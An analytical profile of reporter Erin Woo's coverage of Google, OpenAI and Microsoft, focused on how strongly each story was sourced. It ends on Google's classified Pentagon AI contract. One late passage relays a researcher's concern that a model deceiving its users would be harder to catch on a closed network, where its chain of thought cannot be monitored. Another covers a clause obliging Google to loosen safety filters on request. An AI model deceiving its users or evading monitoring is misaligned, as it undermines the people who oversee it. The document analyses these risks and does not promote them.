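# Erin Woo's reporting on Google, DeepMind and the AI efforts of large technology companies

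## Erin Woo's career and methods up to 2024

Erin Woo is a technology reporter in San Francisco who covers Google for The Wall Street Journal. Before that she spent four years at The Information, a subscription news site about the technology industry, where she wrote about venture capital, social media companies, Google and OpenAI.

Woo's reporting is useful to people who follow AI safety because it covers things Google rarely announces. The company publishes technical reports on its finished models and statements of principle about AI, but seldom discloses arguments between research teams, transfers of staff between projects, or the terms of deals such as the classified Pentagon contract Woo reported on in April 2026. Much of what outsiders know about these matters comes from a few reporters with sources inside the company. These reporters usually don't name their sources, so readers need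 a way to tell well-supported reports from poorly supported ones.

These decisions mostly concern Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, runs the combined laboratory. It builds Gemini, a family of AI models that powers Google's chatbot of the same name. Google is owned by a holding company, Alphabet. Google's main rivals in AI are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has Microsoft as a large investor, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has Google as an investor. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models.

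### From local news to the Google beat

Woo graduated from Stanford University and covered local news for The Mercury News, a newspaper in San Jose, and WNYC, a public radio station in New York. She then covered venture capital and start-ups, first at The New York Times and then at The Information, where she moved on to Twitter, TikTok and Snap and later to Google and Alphabet. On 3 June 2026, Chris Roush reported on the trade site Talking Biz News that OpenAI was now her primary beat (*The Information's Woo moves to the OpenAI beat*). On 10 August, Roush (2026), in *WSJ hires Woo to cover Google*, announced that she would join The Wall Street Journal later that month.

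Woo wrote her first stories for The Information during a slump in start-up funding. On 3 June 2022 she reported that Bolt, which sells checkout software to online shops, was cutting costs and lowering its growth target. That summer she wrote a long feature about venture investors who had more or less stopped looking for deals. But in October she and Amir Efrati, a senior editor at the site, reported that investors were chasing start-ups whose AI produced art, videos and writing, among them Jasper AI, which had raised money at a $1.5 billion valuation. OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks later. Woo first covered AI as a business subject, looking at who was paying whom, and much of her later reporting on Google takes the same angle.

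Musk bought Twitter in the same month, October 2022, and Woo spent much of the following winter reporting on layoffs there. These are small stories, but they show how she works and the limits of her method. In one, The Information reported that Twitter had dismissed about 40 data scientists and engineers who worked on advertising. Both the number and the motive came from one person "with direct knowledge of the layoffs", who said Twitter's leaders thought the advertising product was failing and data science was unimportant. Woo's *Twitter Lays Off at Least 50 in Relentless Cost Cuts* followed on Saturday 25 February 2023 and described what was at least the eighth round of cuts under Musk.

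Quartz (2023) compared Woo's figure of "at least 50" cuts with two others. Zoë Schiffer of the newsletter Platformer had heard that the number was "well above 50", and The New York Times put it at upwards of 200. Woo's figure was compatible with both because it was a minimum, which is often all a reporter can confirm when she publishes within hours and can reach only a few people. If the Times was right, anyone who read her figure as an estimate of the total would have understated the cuts by a factor of at least four.

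A story from October 2023 comes closer to the concerns of AI safety, because it described a company dropping a safeguard for a reason unrelated to whether the safeguard worked. Just after Hamas attacked Israel, The Information reported, under Woo's byline alone, that X, as Musk had renamed Twitter, had in recent months shut down an internal tool that could identify when different accounts shared the same or similar media, which is a sign of an organised campaign. Woo learned this from inside the company. The tool ran on Google Cloud, which X was moving away from to reduce costs, as The Information explained in a shorter item. Semafor soon cited the report in its own account of misinformation on X, but added no evidence for it. The European Commission later opened an investigation into X's content moderation, which Woo also covered, but the timing alone does not show that her story prompted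 it.

### OpenAI in November 2023 and the award

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. Woo is listed first in the bylines of three exclusives that The Information published over the next two days.

She wrote the earliest of them with Anissa Gardizy, Aaron Holmes and Efrati. They reported that Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, had told a companywide meeting that OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was stable and that Microsoft's leaders had expressed "utmost confidence" in the company. They also reported that those leaders had learned of the firing only five to ten minutes before the public did. Woo, Gardizy and Efrati then reported that OpenAI was "optimistic" about bringing back Altman and Greg Brockman, its former chairman and president. On Sunday, Woo and Efrati reported that both men were at the company's San Francisco headquarters,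 where executives were pressing the board to reinstate them.

The optimism was premature. That night the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Altman didn't return until the following Tuesday. This doesn't make the weekend's reporting false, because the reporters attributed the optimism to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who had told staff on Saturday night that the company was optimistic. The reporters had good access to the executives who wanted Altman back, but the directors who had to agree were a separate group, and Kwon's hopes were weak evidence of what they would do.

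The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an American association of business journalists, gave this coverage its 2023 breaking-news award for small newsrooms. SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Awards* lists the entry as "OpenAI Fires Its CEO" and names eight reporters, with Woo first. The judges called the stories well-sourced and praised their "good, real-time context" (SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Honorees*). SABEW listed no individual articles, but judging by the bylines, Woo contributed the three exclusives and short items written alongside them.

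Jon Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo, Gardizy and Efrati wrote the best-known safety story of that weekend, on how OpenAI's employees had disagreed over AI "safety" before the firing. Their bylines appear in the list of popular articles beneath Efrati's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO*. Woo shared the award with all four but was not credited on that story.

Woo shared another team award the next year, when SABEW honoured her, Juro Osawa, Jing Yang and Sri Muppidi for three 2024 articles on TikTok's efforts to avoid a ban in the United States. The judges, quoted by The Information, said the four "did a masterful job sourcing these stories" and singled out the finding that TikTok had loosened its content moderation while courting conservatives.

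### Exclusives, briefs, columns and charts

By October 2024 Woo was reporting on Google for The Information. That month, in *Google Preps AI That Takes Over Computers*, she reported that Google was developing an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent, code-named Project Jarvis, would take over a person's web browser to gather research, buy a product or book a flight. Engadget's *Google is reportedly developing 'Jarvis' AI* relayed her reporting that the agent captured frequent screenshots, interpreted them, and then clicked a button or typed into a text field, and that Google might preview it as soon as December. Google did show a browser agent that December, under the name Project Mariner.

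The Information labels the Jarvis article "exclusive", a term it uses for stories that it reported itself and that no other outlet had. A second item, "Google Is Developing AI to Take Over Computers", appears directly above it in Woo's archive there and is a brief that repeats the news in a line or two. A search for Jarvis will turn up both, plus a dozen rewrites elsewhere, all based on the same three sources.

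Most briefs contain no original reporting. Woo's include items on Google adding Gemini to its Workspace subscriptions and on a European court overturning a Google fine, both of which any outlet could have written from public information. During the OpenAI crisis, The Information based one on a timeline Brockman posted on X. But a brief occasionally relies on a primary document. One in Woo's archive from the same weekend relayed a memo to employees from Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs (The Information).

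Newsletter columns are harder to classify because they mix new facts with commentary and news the site has already broken. Woo has written for AI Agenda, the site's AI newsletter, with Palazzolo and with Victor, and for Creator Economy, which covers social media. An AI Agenda column by Gardizy in October 2023, for instance, opened with a Microsoft chip project that "we reported back in April". When a claim about Google appears only in a column, it is worth looking for the earlier article behind it, which will contain the sourcing.

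The Information also sells organisation charts of companies, and the Sunday story on Altman's return to the office pointed readers to one of OpenAI. A chart may combine public job titles with reporting lines that the company has never disclosed, without showing which is which.

All of this depends on subscribers and on the site's independence from the companies it covers. Lessin, who founded The Information in 2013 and runs it, writes that she owns it outright, with no venture capital or corporate owners. She adds that it sometimes makes business deals, such as event sponsorships, with companies it covers. She says these deals never affect coverage, though readers have only her word for that.

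### How to read a sourcing line

Sources at technology companies ask reporters to withhold their names for several reasons. Sifted (2023), a European start-up publication, lists fear for a career, a non-disclosure agreement with an employer, and fear of other retribution. Newsrooms have their own rules for granting anonymity. At the investigative site The Intercept, for example, reporters and editors decide together whether anonymity is justified and check that the facts are corroborated, according to its *Editorial Policies and Procedures*. Readers don't see this process, only the phrase used to describe the source.

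The phrase "two people with direct knowledge" means that the reporter found two sources who each knew the matter first-hand, for example from having been in the meeting or worked on the product. "A person familiar with the matter" is weaker because it means a single source, who may have heard the news from a colleague. Woo relied on "a person familiar with the situation" for everything in *Twitter Lays Off Engineers in Infrastructure Org*, and on "three people with direct knowledge of the product" for her reporting on Jarvis. Journalists use these phrases by habit, without fixed definitions, so they are more useful for comparing the sourcing of reports than for deciding exactly how much confidence to place in one. Multiple sources also aren't necessarily independent, since two people may both have learned something from the same email.

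Summaries can easily lose the distinction between sources with direct knowledge of a project and sources who are familiar with it. Woo's Jarvis report cited three people with direct knowledge, but The Decoder, a site that covers AI, described them as "familiar with the project". Anyone who read only that summary would have thought the story less firmly sourced than it was, which is one reason to check the original wording.

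Sourcing may also vary in strength within a single article. The first OpenAI exclusive attributed Murati's remarks to "people with knowledge of the meeting", but attributed the claim that Microsoft had only minutes of warning to one "person with direct knowledge". The plural sources are good evidence that Murati spoke those words, but much weaker evidence that Microsoft felt "utmost confidence", because that claim passed from Microsoft's leaders to Murati, then to the staff and then to the reporters, and Murati had every reason to reassure the staff.

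The most helpful lines explain how the sources got their information. In a later story, *Google Developing Software AI Agent, Pinterest-Like Feature Ahead of I/O*, Woo cited three people and said that one way they knew about the product was from seeing demonstrations. Someone who has watched a demonstration can describe what a tool appears to do, but not necessarily whether it works reliably or whether Google will ever release it.

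A document spares a reporter from relying on anyone's memory of the wording, but other doubts remain. Makanju's memo, for example, shows that she told employees the executives had a plan they were working towards. She gave no details, and the memo can't show how good the plan was, or even that there was much of one. Documents can also be drafts, or extracts that somebody chose to leak.

Sworn testimony is usually the strongest of these forms of evidence on a point of fact, because the witness is named, opposing lawyers can ask questions, and lying is a crime. But it tends to arrive long after the decision it concerns, and witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask, which in a competition or contract case may have little to do with safety.

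## January 2025 to early 2026: Google's race with OpenAI

At the start of 2025 Google was still trying to catch up with ChatGPT. By December, Altman was telling OpenAI's staff to put other projects aside because ChatGPT risked falling behind. Woo covered the whole reversal, but she broke only some of the news herself. For instance, her January 2025 archive at The Information includes a brief on Google investing more than $1 billion in Anthropic, which the Financial Times had reported first, and one on Google supplying AI tools to the Israeli military, which The Washington Post had reported first.

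### The Gemini chatbot and the search trial

On 2 April 2025 Google replaced Sissie Hsiao, who had led its Gemini chatbot since it was called Bard, with Josh Woodward, who ran Google Labs. Labs was the group behind a popular tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Semafor broke the news, and Woo wrote a brief about it. Albergotti (2025), in *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*, quoted a memo in which Hassabis told staff that the move would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app". Albergotti thought the products built around AI models had come to matter as much as the models themselves.

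Three weeks later Woo was in a Washington courthouse. Amit Mehta, a federal judge, had ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and was now deciding on remedies. The Justice Department and a group of states wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, end the exclusive deals that put its search app on Android phones, and share its search index and its data on what people search for and which results they click. Woo wrote in an AI Agenda column for The Information that much of the hearing was about AI, because the government wanted to stop Google from using its hold on search to dominate AI products.

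Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, testified on Tuesday 22 April. Woo wrote a brief on Google's refusal to give OpenAI search data, an article on OpenAI's interest in Chrome, and the column. The Information labelled none of them exclusive, since Turley spoke in open court. SiliconANGLE (2025) credited The Information with his answer on whether OpenAI would buy Chrome: "Yes, we would, as would many other parties". But Siegler, in *OpenAI Open to the Idea of Buying a Browser*, quoted the same words from reporting by three Bloomberg journalists.

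Google's refusal was unusually well documented because the government had the correspondence. Fradin (2024) gave OpenAI's account in *OpenAI and Google Search API*, an email to Google that became a trial exhibit. OpenAI had asked for access to Google's search API on 25 July 2024, the day it announced a prototype search tool called SearchGPT. Google's senior leaders discussed the request, and on 13 August Google turned it down, saying a partnership would involve "too many complexities". Fradin asked what the complexities were. Profit's *Google rejects OpenAI's request to access search API* gave Google's reason as "competitive concerns", which may well be true, but Fradin did not mention that explanation.

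Fradin's email also shows that OpenAI had asked to use Google's Search API, which lets another company's software send a query and get results back. That is narrower than the "search data" in Woo's headline. The Justice Department was asking for much more, including the index and click records, which a competitor could use to improve its own search engine. Turley testified that Google's data would have helped OpenAI with the "long tail" of uncommon searches. He was well placed to know, but his employer stood to gain from the remedy.

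His answer about Chrome showed the court only that OpenAI was willing to buy it, since Google had no intention of selling. Woo, Sahil Patel and Efrati had published better evidence of OpenAI's plans in a November 2024 exclusive for The Information. They reported that OpenAI had considered building its own browser, and cited people who had seen prototypes or designs of the products described in the article. OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025.

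Mehta also asked Turley at the hearing about the financial terms of Apple's arrangement with OpenAI, under which Siri passes questions it can't answer to ChatGPT. Woo reported that Turley replied, "at a high level, we offer a share of our revenue". Siegler took this as a sign that the deal might involve payment after all. The Irish Times' *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome browser, ChatGPT chief says* (2025) reported Turley's complaint that OpenAI had been unsuccessful with Android phone makers. A Google executive had acknowledged earlier that Google began paying Samsung in January to install Gemini on its phones.

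Woo noted in a brief for The Information that, at the closing arguments in May, Mehta called a sale of Chrome "a little cleaner and a little more elegant" than some of the other remedies. But on 2 September he let Google keep Chrome and continue paying Apple and others to make Google their default search engine. He barred exclusive contracts, under which a partner agrees not to carry a competitor's product, for Gemini as well as Search and Chrome. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

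Woo covered the ruling in a brief and a longer article, then wrote a follow-up for The Information on how the data order left small rivals "hanging". Siegler's headline was "Google, Apple, and Mozilla Win in the Antitrust Case Google Lost". According to StartupTalky's *Google Refuses to Share Data with ChatGPT Maker OpenAI, Tells Court*, Google had been spending more than $20 billion a year on the default deals, and Mehta required it to put them up for bidding every year. Google appealed in January 2026 and told the court it could not share data with rivals, including OpenAI.

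### Altman's memo and Nadella's email

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Woo wrote an AI Agenda column about it and a brief for The Information. In the brief, she reported that the model outperformed its predecessor on all the major benchmarks.

Two days later she and Palazzolo published an exclusive in The Information, *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google* (2025), based on an internal memo Altman had written the month before. OpenAI's researchers had heard that Google had developed a new model in a way that apparently leapfrogged OpenAI. Altman told staff that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". He added that OpenAI was catching up fast. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment.

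The memo is better evidence of Altman's worries than of how good Google's model was, because he was repeating what his researchers had heard. Palazzolo and Woo also gave figures that help explain those worries. OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue that year and projected that it would burn more than $100 billion in the years ahead, while Google had generated over $70 billion in free cash flow in the previous four quarters. ChatGPT was still well ahead of Gemini in usage and revenue.

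Later accounts muddled the timing. On 2 December Fortune (2025) wrote that Altman had sent the memo "last week", and on 17 December it attributed the phrase "rough vibes" to a different memo, the "code red" of 1 December. In October Altman was making a forecast about a model that Google hadn't released, but by December he was responding to one that people were already using.

Palazzolo and Woo also broke the "code red" story, as their colleague Abram Brown noted in a newsletter for The Information. Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT's personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability, and to delay work on advertising, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own sources, one of whom described a call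 for a "surge". OpenAI in effect confirmed the story within eight days, when Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, discussed the effort on stage at a Fortune conference on 9 December.

Altman's word "temporary" has proved fairly accurate. Nine months after the exclusive, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

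Microsoft was also comparing itself with Gemini. On 22 December 2025 Aaron Holmes, Woo and Efrati reported in an exclusive that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was pressing his deputies to improve Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's products. The story was well outside Woo's usual beat. The Information had reviewed an email thread in which a Microsoft manager remarked that Gemini had got better at handling files in Google Drive. Nadella complained that Microsoft's own tools for connecting Copilot to Gmail and Outlook "for [the] most part don't really work" and were "not smart".

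The Decoder also relayed the story's account of weekly meetings at which Nadella questioned employees and an internal chat channel where he posted detailed criticism to about 100 top engineers. Other outlets' reporting is consistent with this. Windows Central's *AI isn't optional at Microsoft* recounted a Business Insider report of a weekly AI meeting and a dedicated channel, and PYMNTS's *Microsoft CEO Injects 'Sense of Urgency' Into AI Efforts* summarised a Financial Times report of 30 December on an overhaul of Microsoft's senior leadership. It seems safe to believe Nadella had become unusually involved in the product. His verdict on the Gmail and Outlook tools is harder to rely on, because a chief executive trying to hurry his engineers has a reason to be harsh.

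### Staff, deals and internal speech

In March 2025 The Information published an organisation chart, *Google DeepMind*, alongside Woo's article *Google DeepMind's Expanding Org*. The chart showed about 5,600 employees under Hassabis, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Woo described the laboratory as being in a "near constant state of flux". Some of the growth came from existing Google teams, because Hassabis had taken over the Gemini chatbot and AI Studio, which makes software for developers.

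His role shrank again in August 2026, when he handed daily management of the laboratory to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change shifted power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

Woo's exclusive for The Information on diversity language, also from March 2025, had much thinner sourcing than the Altman story. One person with direct knowledge told her that Google employees had instructed staff doing user research on the company's devices to remove terms related to diversity, equity and inclusion from their documents or restrict access to them. She reported that staff received a list of replacements, such as "build for all" and "universal design", and had to go back through work several years old. New wording might change little about a study,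 but restricting access could stop other teams from finding its results.

Google's public actions make the report more plausible but don't confirm it. Fortune reported that the company had dropped its diversity hiring goals in February. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus* described similar edits to a public page, which the watchdog group The Midas Project had spotted. However, Woo's source described instructions to people working on devices, which don't establish a rule for all of Google's research.

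The Windsurf story had firmer support. On Friday 11 July 2025, Miles Kruppa, Natasha Mascarenhas and Woo reported that Google would pay $2.4 billion for staff and technology from Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant. OpenAI had been in talks to buy the whole company for $3 billion. Google and Windsurf both confirmed that Google was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of his staff. Google declined to discuss the price, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025), but Bloomberg's sources gave the same figure. So did a source in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*, by Cai, Hu and Lamba for Reuters.

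Google bought a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology and hired the employees it wanted, but took no stake in the company. Days later, the start-up Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its more than 350 business customers, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*. The employees Google hired joined Google DeepMind to work on coding agents, a field in which it was still trying to catch up with Anthropic the following year.

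The reporters' explanation of why OpenAI's talks with Windsurf had failed was less certain. Two people familiar with the discussions told The Information that Windsurf's team had worried about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which required OpenAI to share its technology. The reporters presented this as one of several reasons. People close to a failed deal often have an interest in how others explain it, and this explanation put much of the blame on Microsoft, which was not part of the talks.

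Google lost staff that month as well. Kalley Huang and Woo reported that Meta had hired three Google DeepMind researchers who had worked on a version of Gemini that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Meta hires three Google AI researchers who worked on gold medal model* (2025), an Investing.com summary, named them as Tianhe Yu, Cosmo Du and Weiyue Wang and attributed the news to sources familiar with the matter. The hires show that Meta could recruit from a successful Google project, but they aren't enough to judge how much Google lost.

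In a November exclusive, Sylvia Varnham O'Regan and Woo reported that Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's AI work, had argued with colleagues on internal forums about transgender identity, the Gaza conflict and other topics, and that Google had deleted his posts. Shazeer co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He left Google in 2021, after it refused to release a chatbot he had built, and founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid that company about $2.7 billion, officially to license its technology, and Shazeer agreed to return, according to an article excerpted by OODA Loop. The exclusive's headline called him a "$2.7 Billion AI Hire", although Google paid that money to Character.AI.

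The Information had viewed a copy of one post, which Shazeer wrote in the spring of 2025 in reply to advice on supporting transgender and nonbinary colleagues. "I do not believe that humans have an attribute called gender," he wrote. Only a comparison with other cases could show whether Google treated him more gently than it would have treated a less valuable employee. Woo had covered a related case in July, when Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, called the United Nations "transparently antisemitic" in a message to colleagues, but a founder isn't an ordinary employee either. Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026, according to Byoviral's *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things* (2026), though the move doesn't show that he left because of the dispute.

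### Gemma and Character.AI

Woo also wrote briefs about two cases of alleged harm from AI products, but she uncovered neither of them.

In early November 2025 Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio. Gemma is a family of models that developers can download and run on their own computers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had written to the company claiming that the model had fabricated rape allegations against her. Woo's headline, "Google Pulls AI Model Following Defamation Accusations", makes the withdrawal sound more complete than it was. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep running it, so the model could still produce the same kind of falsehood elsewhere. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a tool for consumers to ask factual questions, which explains why it closed off AI Studio, where people had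 been doing so.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families who alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to their children killing or harming themselves, as Woo summarised in a brief for The Information. The families had also sued Google because of its ties to Character.AI, which Shazeer had co-founded. Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots the previous November. The companies avoided a trial that might have produced testimony and internal documents like those from the search case, and no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

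## April 2026: Google's classified AI contract with the Pentagon

In April 2026 Woo published two exclusives in The Information about a contract that Google has kept private. On 16 April she reported that Google was negotiating with the US Defense Department, and on 28 April she reported the terms of the signed deal. Most of what the public knows about those terms comes from her reporting. The contract caused an uproar inside Google, partly because the company had given up a similar project in 2018 after its staff protested.

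### Project Maven and the Anthropic dispute

That was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, noted that the company removed this promise in February 2025. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now sells Maven, and the US military has used it to select targets in the conflict with Iran, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

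In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It then decided it wanted fewer conditions. In January 2026 it gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the spring trying to stop Google from agreeing.

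Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company to drop these limits by a Friday deadline. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a term for a company or product that could threaten the security of sensitive data. The Pentagon also told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own classified deal on the day of the deadline.

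More than 900 Google employees publicly urged the company to support Anthropic's limits, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to a March New York Times report quoted by Turner, the brief reminded Pentagon officials of the Maven protests, and some of them feared Google would back out again. Google therefore had a commercial reason to show that it would not back out.

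### The negotiations

Woo was the sole author of The Information's 16 April story. Two people with direct knowledge of the discussions told her that Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use Gemini in classified settings, meaning closed government networks for secret work. One of them said the agreement would allow all lawful uses, and that Google had proposed extra wording to prevent Gemini's use for autonomous weapons (including targeting) and mass surveillance inside the United States unless humans kept "appropriate" oversight and control.

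Other outlets had already reported the talks. In late February Turner told colleagues about press reports that Google was "close" to a classified deal. Woo added the terms, including the limits Google wanted, which only one of her sources described. That person may have wanted to make Google look principled. Twelve days later Woo quoted almost the same phrase from the signed contract, including the word "appropriate". This supports her source's description, but less strongly than it seems to, because the same person could have supplied both.

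### The terms of the contract

The second exclusive was The Information's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal With Pentagon Amid Employee Opposition*. Woo attributed the terms to "a person familiar with the matter", which is weaker sourcing than in her first story. But she quoted exact phrases, which suggests that somebody read her the text or showed it to her. A Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post relayed four terms.

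The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The law is therefore the main limit, and government lawyers are usually the first to decide what it permits. Turner had warned his colleagues about this in February, pointing out that the Pentagon considered it legal to have killed more than 150 people in strikes on boats off Venezuela.

Another clause covers autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, and mass surveillance inside the United States. It states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either purpose unless humans keep appropriate oversight and control. Google could show its staff this wording as a safeguard.

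The agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". A company that sells office software to an army has no such right either, but Google's staff were worried that its AI might be used to help choose whom to kill.

Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and run separate software that blocks others. The military has harmless reasons to change some of these safeguards, such as letting a bomb-disposal team ask a model about explosives, but the clause, as Woo reported it, isn't limited to harmless changes. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Nolan that if a safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it.

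### Why "should not" is weaker than "shall not"

Bullock also said that the phrase "should not be used for," in the wording on surveillance and weapons, means such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract, according to The Decoder. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person must be involved between when a target is identified and when the order to fire is given.

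Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys the location records of several million American phones from a data broker and asks Gemini to work out who attended a series of protests, where they live and whom they meet. Legal experts in Nolan's article say that current law allows the government to buy data like this and feed it to AI, so the office could call the project a lawful government purpose.

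The project would also be domestic mass surveillance. But an official could argue that analysts check Gemini's results, and that this counts as appropriate human oversight. If Gemini refused the task, the office could ask Google to adjust the filter, and Google would have to help. Google would have no right to veto the operation, and it probably wouldn't object, because it would have no way of finding out about the operation on a classified network.

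An enforceable limit would state that the Pentagon "shall not" do this, let Google suspend the service if it did, and give someone the means to check. Turner had drafted a 25-page proposal with similar terms in March. Under it, Google would have refused to let its AI turn bulk data into intelligence on people who weren't already under investigation. A neutral auditor would have checked that humans controlled each use of force. Where the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have demanded to see the legal memos behind it.

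Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never did. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms, and thinks Google should then have walked away. His account is first-hand but one-sided, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

### What others confirmed

A Google spokesperson told The Information that the company had amended an existing contract, and a Pentagon official then confirmed the deal to Bloomberg for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the deal was signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, the day before Woo's story.

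There is also good evidence that the permitted uses are broad. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed the phrase "all lawful use", and on 1 May the Pentagon itself announced that Google and other companies would supply AI for "lawful operational use". The evidence for the clause on surveillance and weapons is indirect, because it comes from a Google spokesperson who repeated much of the clause's language in a public statement.

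Only the clauses on the veto and the safety filters still rest on Woo's single source. Reuters said it could not verify her report, and Axios credited The Information for the point about filters. Turner repeated both points on X, but his post doesn't count as a second source because he had learned of the deal from a Signal group chat and later quoted a news report for the terms.

Critics rely heavily on these two clauses, which nobody has independently confirmed. The clauses are still probably accurate, because Woo's phrasing was specific and Google's spokesperson, who discussed the contract with The Information, did not dispute them in any remarks that other outlets relayed.

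Some retellings made the contract sound looser than Woo had reported. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* said it had no "carve-outs" for surveillance and weapons, although the contract has wording on both. The OECD's AI-generated summary from July, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), went further by calling the deal "unrestricted" in its title. Readers of either would have missed the dispute over whether the contract's wording on surveillance and weapons is binding.

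### The staff letter and Google's reply

On the Monday of the signing, Google employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified military work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", they wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The article appeared just after noon Washington time, about four hours before the signing if the 4 p.m. signing time Bloomberg reported was also Washington time. Pichai had little time to consider the letter, although the negotiations had been public knowledge for weeks.

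Reports differ on the number of signatures. The Next Web reported more than 560, then more than 580 in *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. A week later, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan the total was around a thousand. People probably kept signing, and the early counts came from the organisers.

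The signers mainly argued that Google can't see what the military does with its models on a classified network, because the network has no connection to the company's own systems. They concluded that Google could avoid complicity only by rejecting all classified work. Turner signed, but he thought a complete ban went too far, since his own proposal would have allowed uses such as missile defence. After Woo's story, he wrote on X that Google had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" and called the deal "shameful".

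Google defended itself by pointing to other companies doing the same thing, telling the Washington Examiner that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Its spokesperson said it remained committed to the "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This describes Google's own position and leaves open whether the Pentagon has to follow it.

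Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded to staff in a memo on Tuesday 28 April. He wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times report cited in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Google also told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that Walker never explicitly acknowledged the new agreement in the memo, and that many colleagues still didn't know about it. Those who did had learned of it from Woo's reporting or the coverage that followed.

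Google also argued that it was only providing "API access" to its commercial models. Normally a customer's API requests go to the provider's computers, where the provider can scan them for abuse. Turner thinks Google instead installs its models on servers inside the military's closed network. This is a guess, but it fits how classified systems work. If he is right, API access gives Google no oversight.

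Turner also raised a safety problem that would exist whatever the Pentagon's intentions. Researchers look for deception in an AI system partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He believes any convincing case for the safety of Google's advanced models would depend on this. Google's staff can't read that reasoning in a closed military data centre, and Turner doubts that the military has people trained to do so. A model that was deceiving its users would therefore be harder to catch there.

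Google still seems to turn down some military work. On the day Woo reported the contract, Bloomberg revealed that Google had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February. It did so after an internal ethics review, though it officially blamed a lack of resources. The reviewers knew what the drones were for, but they can't assess a use of Gemini that the Pentagon keeps secret.

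### The comparison with OpenAI

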